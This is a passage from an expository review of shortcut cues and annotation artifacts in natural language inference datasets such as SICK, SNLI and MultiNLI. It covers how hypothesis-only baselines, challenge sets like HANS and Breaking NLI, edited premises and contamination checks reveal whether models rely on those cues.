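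| Overlap and antonym list | 71.0% | 83.6% | 82.6% | 0% |
| Overlap and leftover phrases | 75.8% | 90.4% | 66.6% | 37.8% |
| All features | 84.2% | 86.5% | 83.3% | 77.0% |

The trial data has only 500 pairs, about 74 of them contradictions, so each contradiction changes the last column by more than a point. Even so, the flag alone beat the full system on contradictions. With a single yes-or-no feature, it could answer only contradiction or neutral, so it got every entailment wrong. It also mistook some neutral pairs for contradictions. Judging from the percentages, about 64 contradictions and 41 neutral pairs contained a negation, so at most 61% of negated pairs were contradictions.

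Lai and Hockenmaier expected their antonym list to help with contradictions. It found none, but it raised accuracy on entailments from 63.8% to 82.6% because of how they built it. Dictionaries do not treat "piano" and "guitar" as opposites, so Lai and Hockenmaier collected pairs of phrases that replaced each other at least twice in neutral or contradictory training sentence pairs and never in entailed ones. This gave them boy–girl, cat–dog and sit–stand, but not cut–slice, which also occurred in entailments. The list therefore records which substitutions rule out entailment in SICK. If two sentences share most of their words and the differences are not on the list, one probably entails the other.

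### Where the cues come from

Each of these cues follows from a step in SICK's construction. SICK's creators inserted negation in the contrasting sentences and paired each one with a normalised sentence, which was nearly always affirmative. A "not" therefore usually meant that one sentence contradicted the other. The neutral exceptions probably include many cross-pairings, such as "The turtle is following the fish" with "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish". The competition's organisers, Marelli and colleagues, remarked that the flag would have failed if they had sometimes added negation to the scrambled sentences too.

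High word overlap suggests entailment because the similar sentences keep nearly all the words of the original, while randomly paired sentences share few. The scrambled sentences were meant to remove this cue, but most of them also add, drop or change a word.

The antonym list works on new pairs because the creators repeatedly made the same substitutions. Bestgen (2014), in *CECL*, tested how well these swaps predict relatedness, using training pairs that differ in one content word, such as "woman" for "man". For each swap, Bestgen averaged the relatedness scores of the pairs that contained it in a set of 3,500, then used that average to predict the score of any pair with the same swap in another 1,500. The predictions for 92 such pairs had a correlation of 0.83 with the real scores, although they ignored the rest of the sentence. The test covered only this kind of pair and measured relatedness,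 not entailment. Bestgen also points out that the result does not prove annotators ignored the rest of the sentence.

Bestgen's competition entry used little more than a list of words that occur more often in one sentence than in the other, plus a score for how similar the words are. It did not record which sentence had the extra word. This omission hardly matters in SICK, because when entailment holds in only one direction, the entailing sentence always comes first. Without this ordering, it should be a serious handicap, since "a dog runs" entails "an animal runs" but not the reverse. The entry scored 80.0% and finished sixth.

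### What the competition rewarded

The leading entries used very different methods and finished close together:

| System | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois-LH (Lai and Hockenmaier) | 84.6% | Overlap, negation, antonyms and phrase similarity |
| ECNU | 83.6% | Many similarity measures combined |
| UNAL-NLP | 83.1% | Word matching, negation, antonyms and dictionary definitions |
| SemantiKLUE | 82.3% | Word matching at several levels |
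| The Meaning Factory | 81.6% | Logical proof, paraphrases and relatedness |
| CECL (Bestgen) | 80.0% | Differing words and word similarity |

*The Meaning Factory* (Bjerva, Bos and colleagues, 2014) came closest to doing inference as a logician would. The system translated both sentences into formal logic and ran a theorem prover to check whether the second followed from the first or conflicted with it. This scored 77.6%, and rewording sentences with a database of paraphrases raised the score to 79.6%. The last two points came from a classifier that changed some neutral answers to entailment when the predicted relatedness was high. This works on SICK because nearly all its entailments have high relatedness scores.

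In *UNAL-NLP*, Jimenez, Dueñas and colleagues (2014) tested an unofficial version of their system that did better than logic alone. It used only string matching, which compares words by their three-letter sequences, and flags for negative words. It scored 80.2%, less than three points below their official entry, which also used syntax, antonyms and word meanings. A score of 80% on SICK therefore doesn't show whether a system relied on logical proofs or on matching letters.

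The official UNAL-NLP entry got 835 of the 4,927 test pairs wrong. It missed a paraphrase in 420 of them and treated different words as similar in 413, for instance by deciding that two dogs playing by a tree entails two dogs sleeping by a tree. It missed a negation in only 94. Some pairs had more than one kind of error.

Marelli and colleagues called the reliance on negative words and antonyms brittle and wanted future versions of SICK to control for such patterns. Gururangan and colleagues later cited Lai and Hockenmaier's results as an early demonstration of such cues in an inference dataset.

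### Comparing SNLI's sentences

SNLI's creators wanted to see how far a simple classifier could get on their own data, and ran the same one on SICK. Bowman and colleagues gave it six types of feature:

1. how many short word sequences from the hypothesis also occur in the premise
2. the difference in length
3. the number and share of words in common
4. every word and every pair of neighbouring words in the hypothesis
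5. every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word of the same part of speech (cross-unigrams)
6. the same pairings for two-word sequences, matched on the second word's part of speech (cross-bigrams)

The first three are unlexicalised, meaning that the classifier gets no information about which words are involved. The table shows test accuracy and, in brackets, the share of the majority-class baseline's errors that each version avoided.

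| Features | SNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | 34.3% | 56.7% |
| Unlexicalised (types 1–3) | 50.4% (25%) | 69.6% (30%) |
| Without cross-bigrams (types 1–5) | 71.6% (57%) | 77.0% (47%) |
| All six types | 78.2% (67%) | 77.8% (49%) |

Unlexicalised features score 19 points higher on SICK than on SNLI, mostly because SICK's baseline is higher. The datasets differ more in the gain from lexical features, which raise accuracy by almost 28 points on SNLI and about eight on SICK. SNLI's much larger training set explains some of this, since cross-bigrams are too rare to learn from SICK's 4,500 training pairs. The SICK classifier also lacks a flag for "not" in the premise, which may be why it did worse than string matching with negation flags.

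Much of the gain from lexical features on SNLI does not require comparing the two sentences. The fourth feature type contains the same information that fastText used to reach 67.0% from the hypotheses alone. But some of the earliest patterns the classifier learned connect the two sentences, such as "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis, and "a banana" with "person eating". These are still shortcuts, because a caption about someone playing does not entail that the person is outside.

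Word order made little difference to accuracy. A neural network that added up the word vectors in each sentence scored 75.3%, 2.3 points below the best network, which processed the words in order. All the models wrongly predicted that a premise about a German shepherd dog biting a man with padded arm protection entails "A man bit a dog". They also mislabeled a pair in which the premise describes a woman preparing ingredients for a bowl of soup and the hypothesis is "A soup bowl prepares a woman".

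Bowman and colleagues suggest that the models' predictions relied on the hypothesis having the same subject as the premise, as it usually does when both sentences describe one photo. These examples were selected, so they do not show how common such errors are. Researchers later built a challenge set, HANS, to test for them systematically.

The closest equivalent in SNLI to the overlap cue in SICK is containment, where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found containment in 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of the others, which means that a hypothesis with this cue is entailed about 96% of the time. But only around 3% of all pairs have it, so it contributes little to a model's score.

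Containment is also partly legitimate evidence of entailment. Dropping "red" from "a man in a red cap" preserves the truth of a caption. But a model can wrongly learn that dropping words always preserves truth, because captions contain few sentences like "No delegate finished the report on time", which does not entail "No delegate finished the report".

### Checks on a new dataset

A dataset builder can run the same tests before release by training a small classifier on each feature alone, then one on all the features together, and comparing each with the majority-class baseline and a hypothesis-only model.

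| Check | What to measure | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Whether either sentence has a negative word | In SICK, 86.4% of contradictions have one |
| Word overlap | Share of words in common, and containment | 65.0% accuracy on SICK; containment nearly always means entailment in SNLI |
| Length difference | Premise length minus hypothesis length | In SICK, a weak correlation (0.23) with relatedness |
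| Edit distance | Word changes needed to turn one sentence into the other | With two labels, below the baseline on SICK and about six points above it on SNLI |
| Position in the file | The pair's ID number | In SICK, a correlation of 0.49 with relatedness |

The edit-distance result shows why one check is not enough. The two sentences in a SICK pair are often near-copies, and adding "not" or adding "red" is a single edit either way. Edit distance cannot separate these two changes, but the negation flag can. The ID numbers are a different sort of leak, which the builder can remove by shuffling the pairs. Bjerva and colleagues found that adding the IDs raised their relatedness system's correlation from 0.827 to 0.842, but left them out of the official entry.

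Builders should also report every score by label. An overall accuracy of 61.0% understates how informative the negation flag is, because contradictions are only about one seventh of SICK. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026), which still describes SICK and SNLI as the most widely used datasets for the task, tests language models on random samples with 200 pairs per label. Balancing the sample lowers the majority-class baseline to 33.3% but does not remove the cues. At the rates Lai and Hockenmaier found, the negation flag alone would score about 57% on a balanced sample of SICK.

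A cue can beat the baseline without being a defect, since contradictions often involve negation. But the data should include enough pairs in which the cue predicts the wrong label. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) gives examples of how to write such pairs. "She didn't promise to help him" contradicts "She promised to help him", but "She promised not to help him" is neutral. Both pairs contain a negation, so a flag for negative words cannot tell them apart.

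These checks find only the patterns that someone thought to look for. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody could list every shortcut, because a complete list of tests would amount to a rule-based system that solves the task.

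## Testing whether trained models rely on the cues

The success of a hypothesis-only classifier shows that SNLI's hypotheses contain cues, but not that a model given both sentences uses them. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that these are different models trained on different input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. A person who never sees the premises has to cheat, but one who does see them may still learn to do the task properly.

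To test whether a trained model relies on a cue, researchers use pairs on which the cue and the premise point to different labels. They have picked such pairs out of the existing test set, created them by changing premises, and written new ones. These pairs give better evidence than deleting the premise and seeing whether the model gives the same answer. Elazar and colleagues reject that test because a model that has seen only pairs may react oddly to a single sentence, so its answer could reflect the unfamiliar input rather than reliance on the hypothesis.

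### Easy and Hard pairs

Gururangan and colleagues sorted SNLI's test pairs with their hypothesis-only fastText classifier. The 67% that it labelled correctly became the Easy subset and the other 33% the Hard subset. They then trained three strong models of the time on SNLI, using both sentences of each pair, and scored each subset separately.

| Model | Full test set | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
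| DAM (decomposable attention) | 84.7% | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| ESIM (enhanced sequential inference) | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% |
| DIIN (densely interactive inference) | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% |

The full score should be the average of the other two, weighted by the size of each subset. For DIIN,

0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 = 62.6 + 24.0 = 86.6

which matches the reported 86.5% apart from rounding. The same sum comes within 0.3 points for the other two models.

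Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the bulk of the models' success comes from the Easy pairs, and that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis". The first point is true but is weak evidence of this reliance, because two thirds of the test pairs are Easy and even a perfect model would get two thirds of its correct answers from them. The accuracy gap of about 21 points between the Easy and Hard pairs is better evidence. DIIN makes two thirds of its mistakes on the Hard pairs, which make up one third of the test set.

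A model that used only the same cues as fastText would score zero on the Hard subset, which consists of the pairs fastText gets wrong. Random guessing would score 33%. DIIN scored 72.7%, so it must be using a lot of information from the premise.

Neither number is a clean measure. A different hypothesis-only model would get some Hard pairs right, and Feng and colleagues' BERT classifier solved others when given the hypothesis and one noun from the premise. Part of the 72.7% may therefore come from cues that span both sentences. Some of the gap would probably remain even for a model that ignored every cue, because pairs with wrong or doubtful gold labels should be more common in the Hard subset. A classifier that has learned how hypotheses with a given label usually look is more likely to miss those pairs.

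The models also did worse on the Hard pairs of MultiNLI. DIIN scored 87.6% on the Easy pairs and 64.1% on the Hard ones when the test pairs came from the same genres as the training data. *DBR* (2025), a paper on training models to depend less on shortcuts, reports a model that scored 83.9% on MultiNLI overall and 78.0% on its Hard pairs.

### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

If a model bases its answer on the hypothesis alone, changing the premise should not change the answer. Elazar and colleagues tested this automatically. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, five times per pair, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Two unrelated sentences should normally be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should nearly always change its answer.

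When given random premises, models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. RoBERTa-base changed its answer 73% of the time, so it still predicted entailment or contradiction for about a quarter of the random premises. Models trained on data from the older Recognising Textual Entailment challenges changed their answers at least 97% of the time. Hypothesis-only models gain much less on that data than on MultiNLI.

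The size of the hypothesis-only gain does not reliably predict the result, though. Cues in the data made models inattentive on some datasets but not others. On some reading-comprehension datasets, a model given only part of the input did very well, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the researchers swapped part of it. The test also misses some shortcuts. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment would pass easily, because two random sentences share few words.

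Elazar and colleagues had to leave SNLI out because neutral was the right answer for only 70% of a sample of 50 swapped SNLI pairs. One pair combined a premise about a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard with a hypothesis about a person with a big bag walking over rough terrain. This is a contradiction under the same-scene assumption, since both captions should be about the same person. Random pairs regularly conflict in this way because captions so often mention a man, a woman or a boy.

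Srikanth and Rudinger avoided the problem by manually editing premises. They trained RoBERTa-base on SNLI, where it scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with hypotheses alone. They then chose 300 test pairs that a simple model could label correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from short word sequences, because those pairs were the most likely to contain cues. One researcher rewrote each premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label, and the other checked the new label without seeing the original or intended label.

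One of these hypotheses was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise has a girl walking an ox in a lush green field, so the label was contradiction. In the edited premise, the girl sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, and the hypothesis becomes an entailment. There were 50 pairs for each change of label, and this is how often RoBERTa gave the new label:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy on edited pairs |
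|---|---|---|
| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |

The average is 73%. A model that used only the hypothesis would get almost all of these wrong, because the labels had changed while the hypotheses stayed the same. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that RoBERTa uses the premise and can override a strong cue.

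The paper describes RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% in one of the six rows, where the original hypothesis was neutral and the new premise made it true. Workers wrote neutral hypotheses by adding details such as purposes and relationships, and the model may have learned that premises rarely confirm such details. It apparently applies this pattern even when the premise does confirm them. The row has only 50 pairs, so the 42% could be off by more than ten points in either direction, but it would still be low.

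*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced the premises in SNLI's Easy and Hard subsets with uninformative ones, leaving the model little besides the hypothesis. RoBERTa then scored 23.3 points higher on Easy pairs than on Hard pairs, where it was below chance. Without a useful premise, a model that ignored hypothesis cues should do equally well on both subsets, so RoBERTa does fall back on those cues. But fastText, which never sees a premise, would show a gap of 100 points by construction. RoBERTa's fallback is therefore much weaker than complete reliance, although the usual concern about unfamiliar input still applies.

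### What a hypothesis-only score can prove

These results limit the conclusions a hypothesis-only score can support. Feng and colleagues had shown that a dataset with a low score can still be flawed, because some cues may be visible only when the two sentences are read together. Srikanth and Rudinger showed that models trained on a dataset with a high score do not necessarily ignore the premise. They call such scores "agnostic warning signs", meaning that models could be ignoring the premise but may not be. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper about a different task, treats this distinction as settled.

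The disagreement with Gururangan and colleagues is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Models trained on SNLI do worse when the cues mislead them, by about 20 points on the Hard subset and about 18 on the edited premises, but they still get about 70% right in both tests. One would expect this from a model that uses evidence from both the premise and the hypothesis, and relies on the hypothesis when the premise is hard to interpret.

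Comparing a model's answers with a hypothesis-only model's is less informative. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that an ordinary SNLI model with 89.3% accuracy agreed with a hypothesis-only model 49.85% of the time, and treats a fall to 45% as a sign of less reliance on cues. But a perfect model would agree with a hypothesis-only model on every pair the latter gets right, which is well over half of SNLI. Agreement is evidence of reliance on cues only where the cues give the wrong answer.

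### New pairs that differ by one word

New test pairs can show how models use the premise, as well as whether they use it at all. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg introduced the Breaking NLI test in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing a single word or short phrase. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction under the same-scene assumption. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gave an entailment.

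Every replacement word already occurred in SNLI's training set, so none was new to the models. Three crowdworkers checked each pair. The researchers estimated that a person would score 94.1% on the new pairs and 87.7% on SNLI's own test set, so the new test should have been easier.

| System | SNLI test | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
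| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM plus a dictionary of word relations) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| Dictionary lookup alone | – | 85.8% |

The three models without a dictionary dropped by 22 to 33 points. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) added two more models trained on SNLI, which scored 65.1% and 65.6%.

One problem was the word-overlap cue. A hypothesis that copies its premise almost word for word is rarely a contradiction in SNLI, so models learned to predict entailment for such pairs. ESIM got 99.7% of the pairs with synonyms right, but its errors on the contradictions suggest that this score doesn't reflect knowledge of synonyms. Glockner and colleagues attribute the score to overlap.

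The other was that the models learned word relations one pair at a time. When two words had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training, ESIM was right 40.2% of the time. With one to four such examples it was right 70.6% of the time, and with a hundred or more, 98.5%. It therefore did very well on colours (96.1%), which captions often mention, and badly on planets (3.3%), which they rarely mention. DAM, which keeps its word vectors fixed during training, did worst when the two words had similar vectors. "Japan" and "China" have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, but a photo taken in one was not taken in the other.

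The overall scores should be read with care because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4% and beat every system in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues say the set should only supplement SNLI's own test. The scores for each type of word are more useful than the overall scores.

### New pairs with the same words in a different order

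A test can also keep the same words and change only their order. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) generated about 44,000 such comparisons in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*. Each premise has the form "X is more Y than Z", as in "The woman is more cheerful than the man".

| Type | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman |
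| More/less | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man |

In each row, the two hypotheses contain exactly the same words. A model that ignores word order has to give both the same answer, so it cannot score above 50%.

InferSent, a network that reads words in order, scored 84.8% on SNLI but 50.4%, 50.4% and 45.2% on the first, second and third types of pair. It labelled most pairs with identical words as entailments, and it tended to choose contradiction when the sentences differed by "not" or by "less" in place of "more", whether or not they contradicted each other.

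Dasgupta and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in SNLI. Only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most word overlap were contradictions, compared with 61.2% of pairs containing a word and its opposite and 58.4% of pairs with a negation. InferSent had learned rules that work on captions. To check whether the network itself was the obstacle, they retrained it from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparisons. It then got over 99% of new comparisons right and did no worse on SNLI.

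This is direct evidence that a trained model relied on cues, since the errors match the cues in the data and disappear when the data changes. However, it covers only one narrow construction. Captions seldom compare how cheerful two people are, and a model can fail on such sentences while handling ordinary captions reasonably well.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested a wider range of sentences in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three shortcuts a model might use to decide that a hypothesis is entailed.

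| Shortcut | The model assumes entailment when… | Premise where this fails | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

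For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label, "non-entailment", because the difference was often unclear in these sentences. With two labels, random guessing scores 50%.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested DAM, ESIM, a network that follows each sentence's grammatical structure, and BERT. All four did well on MultiNLI, their training dataset. On HANS, they got nearly every pair right when the shortcut gave the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it didn't. BERT handled word order best, but it always wrongly predicted entailment for pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

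The sentences are harder than captions, and some people find them confusing too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels, with 75% right on entailments and 77% on non-entailments. The models' errors were almost all on non-entailments, as we would expect if they relied on the shortcuts.

McCoy and colleagues searched MultiNLI's training set for the likely source of the lexical-overlap shortcut and found 2,158 pairs that fit it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can handle these pairs with a simple rule about negation and keep the shortcut. That leaves few examples that could teach a model that word order matters. Other researchers had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues think it had the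 necessary grammar but did not learn from MultiNLI to apply it to inference.

They did not train any models on SNLI, but they predicted that any crowdsourced inference dataset would encourage these shortcuts. The prediction probably holds for SNLI, because a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is entailed even more often there, about 96% of the time.

Later models do better on HANS, especially with training designed for the purpose, but it is still hard for some. *DBR* reports 67.4%, about 17 points above guessing. HANS tests one shortcut at a time, while *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) combines three or five kinds of cue in each example. It tests much newer systems, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, and finds that large language models are still misled by these combinations.

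### Language models given an irrelevant premise

Large language models can do the task from instructions alone, without being fine-tuned on SNLI, so they have less opportunity to pick up its annotators' habits. They also seem to depend on the premise more than fine-tuned models do.

De Paiva and colleagues tested this with their 279 pairs from mathematical abstracts. They replaced every premise with the true but irrelevant sentence "Right adjoints preserve limits", and four models from 2024 then labeled between 96% and 100% of the pairs neutral, which is correct. The hypotheses contained some obvious cues, since people had written them to fit a label, as in SNLI. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still have labeled many of the pairs entailment or contradiction.

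This test is fairly easy because the new premise is plainly about something else. It does not show how the models would handle a premise that is close to the hypothesis but neither entails nor contradicts it, and such neutral pairs were the hardest for most of the ten models that de Paiva and colleagues ran on the original abstracts. Results on *SEA-NLI*, the dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, point the same way as the mathematics test. *SEA-NLI* reports that Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 87 on the ordinary pairs when given both sentences and 24 without the premises.

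Showing a language model labelled examples can make it less sensitive to the premise. Elazar and colleagues ran their swap test on a version of GPT-3 with MultiNLI pairs. With instructions only, the model changed its answer for 92.9% of the random premises. With three examples of each label in the prompt, it did so for only 62.0%, although its ordinary accuracy rose. The model may have picked up the style of the hypotheses from the examples, but Elazar and colleagues also suggest it may have already seen MultiNLI's pairs and their labels.

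### Splitting a hypothesis into single facts

Another way to test whether a model's answer depends on the premise is to ask about the parts of the hypothesis. One SNLI premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The premise supports the hypothesis's claim that there are two people but contradicts its claims that they are men and that they cut the grass by hand.

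Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, had a language model split 1,000 SNLI hypotheses this way and asked six models to label the whole pair and each fact separately. The answers should fit together according to three rules:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every fact.
- If it contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one fact.
- If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one fact must be neutral and none may be contradicted.

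| Model | Accuracy on whole pairs | Answers fit together | Answers fit together when the whole-pair answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 46.9% |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy, but GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other less. A model can therefore label a whole pair correctly while misjudging its parts. A model that guessed the label from the general look of the hypothesis would have the same weakness.

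Inconsistency can also come from clumsy facts, such as "The thing being swept is up", which was generated from a sentence about sweeping up a spill. To limit this, the researchers counted only facts that the model labeled as following from the hypothesis, but a clumsy fact could still cause errors when the model compared it with the premise. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are best read as a comparison between whole hypotheses and their parts, and newer models may well have a smaller gap.

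Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, ran a similar test on four smaller models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Their accuracy was between 91.4% and 92.4% on whole hypotheses, and between 0.6 and 0.8 points lower when Huang worked out the label from single facts. A gap of under one point does not support Huang's description of the models as substantially worse at single facts.

The test could hardly have found a large gap, because 89.2% of the hypotheses contained only one fact when split by Huang's method. The count depends on the method used. Srikanth and Rudinger's method divides sentences more finely, and it split one hypothesis about two brothers climbing a tree to get their Frisbee into eight statements. Still, most SNLI hypotheses are short and simple, so the dataset offers few chances to test whether a model can combine several judgements.

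### Slang, emoji and filler words

A model that responds to meaning should give the same label when a sentence changes its style and keeps its content. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, rewrote SNLI's development pairs in four ways:

- slang, such as "gonna" for "going to"
- emoji in place of common nouns and verbs
- an empty filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" at the end of the hypothesis
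- all three together

ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa-large had trained on SNLI, and GPT-4o-mini had only instructions.

| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 89.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.9% | 87.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 81.6% |

Slang made almost no difference. Emoji did, mostly because the models could not represent them well. ELECTRA's vocabulary has no emoji, so the software that prepares its input replaced each one with a marker for an unknown word, and 93.6% of the emoji pairs contained at least one. RoBERTa can represent emoji, but only as several fragments with little meaning. Replacing words with emoji also loses some information, since one emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy". A person might also hesitate over some of these pairs.

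The fillers are more relevant to cues in the hypothesis, because they add no information and both trained models can process them. Yet ELECTRA's accuracy fell by nearly nine points when a filler appeared. It labeled 14% of the entailments as contradictions, including "boys play football deadass", which follows from a premise about two young boys playing football. None of the fillers occurs in the training data, so the model had not learned a link between "deadass" and contradiction. It seems to have treated an unfamiliar word in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction.

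GPT-4o-mini lost only 1.6 points with the fillers. It scored slightly below ELECTRA-small, which has just 14 million parameters, on the original sentences, but above it on every version with emoji or fillers. ELECTRA evidently learned something from SNLI that helps with the original sentences but carries over poorly when their style changes. RoBERTa-large's 93.1% is well above the 87.7% that Glockner and colleagues estimate for a person. That score probably reflects some skill at predicting how SNLI's annotators vote, which a language model working from instructions has less chance to learn.

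### Memory, and SNLI in pre-training data

Large language models could also score well without inference by relying on facts memorized in training. A model could label a hypothesis as entailed because it matches one of those facts, whatever the premise. Captions leave little room for this, because nobody can know in advance whether an unnamed man on an unnamed beach is holding a guitar. The risk is greater for datasets about famous people and events.

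A more serious possibility is that a model has memorized SNLI itself. The pairs and their labels have been public since 2015, and language models learn from huge collections of internet text during pre-training. If that text included SNLI, a model could have been trained on the answers, a problem known as contamination.

*Lost in Inference* (2024) tested whether contamination raised scores, using two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers had trained both from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. They marked a test pair as contaminated if enough of its text also appeared in the training data. With a low threshold, large parts of SNLI counted as contaminated, but this had almost no effect on the scores. The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from the premises, which are captions from a public collection. Seeing a caption online does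 not reveal the label of a hypothesis that a crowdworker later wrote for it.

Newer evidence on MultiNLI fits this explanation. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) searched the public pre-training data of the language model OLMo and found 21% of the MultiNLI premises, but only 18 (4%) of the 448 hypotheses that were at least 13 words long. The premises come from published text, while the hypotheses exist mainly in the dataset.

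These checks do not rule out contamination in commercial models, whose training data is secret, and a search for matching text would miss a copy of the data in a different format. Contamination is less of a problem for the tests with changed premises, because any label a model has memorised for an SNLI pair is wrong once the premise has been edited to change that label.

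## Using models trained on captions for other text

SICK should be an easy test for a model trained on SNLI, because both datasets describe everyday scenes and some of their sentences come from the same Flickr captions. In the paper that introduced SNLI, Bowman and colleagues ran this test with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word and produces one vector for it.

| Training data | Accuracy on SICK's training pairs | Accuracy on SICK's test pairs |
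|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| SICK only | 100.0% | 71.3% |
| SNLI, then SICK | 99.9% | 80.8% |

The model trained only on SNLI scored ten points below the majority-class baseline of 56.7%. The model trained only on SICK memorised its 4,500 training pairs, which were too few for it to learn much that worked on new ones. For the third result, the team continued training the SNLI network on SICK. Only the final layer, which turns the network's output into a label, and the vectors for words missing from SNLI started afresh. The team began with small adjustments so that early training on SICK would not erase what the network had learned.

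Training the network on SNLI and then on SICK scored 9.5 points higher than training on SICK alone, and came within four points of the competition's winner. The network had evidently learned something useful from SNLI, although the labels it had learned there were wrong for SICK. The same method failed on data from the third Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, where 800 training pairs were not enough for the model to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of text.

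### Why two caption datasets disagree

The SNLI model labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, so it must have got fewer than half of them right. Because neutral pairs are 56.7% of the test set, mistakes on them lowered its accuracy by at least 28 percentage points and made up more than half of its errors.

Bowman and colleagues suggest that the SNLI and SICK teams presented the labelling task in slightly different ways. The most likely difference is the same-scene assumption, since only the SNLI team told annotators that both sentences described one photo.

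Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, found the same problem with six stronger models, including BERT. After training on SNLI, the models scored 53.1% to 56.9% on all of SICK, where always answering neutral scores 56.9%. BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction for a pair about a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a leaf-covered gravel road. The pair is labeled neutral in SICK, but most SNLI workers would probably have called it a contradiction too.

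Some errors went the other way. BERT called "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" neutral, although SICK labels them a contradiction. Captions almost never contain a negation, so SNLI gives a model little practice with negated premises. The paper prints only a few randomly chosen errors, too few to tell how much each cause contributes. Training on SNLI and MultiNLI together, about 943,000 pairs, hardly helped, raising BERT's score on SICK to just 59.1%.

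### Checking claims against the wrong page

The same-scene assumption causes more problems in fact-checking. A typical system searches for passages related to a claim, then gives an NLI model each passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Many of the passages are about a different person or event, and a model trained to treat the premise and hypothesis as descriptions of the same scene will label some of these passages as contradicting the claim when they do not.

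In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built a test set, RefNLI, to measure this. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each by keyword search, and used a RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets to classify every sentence. From the sentences on the wrong pages, they sampled 1,143 that the model had classified as supporting or contradicting the claim, and labelled them by hand.

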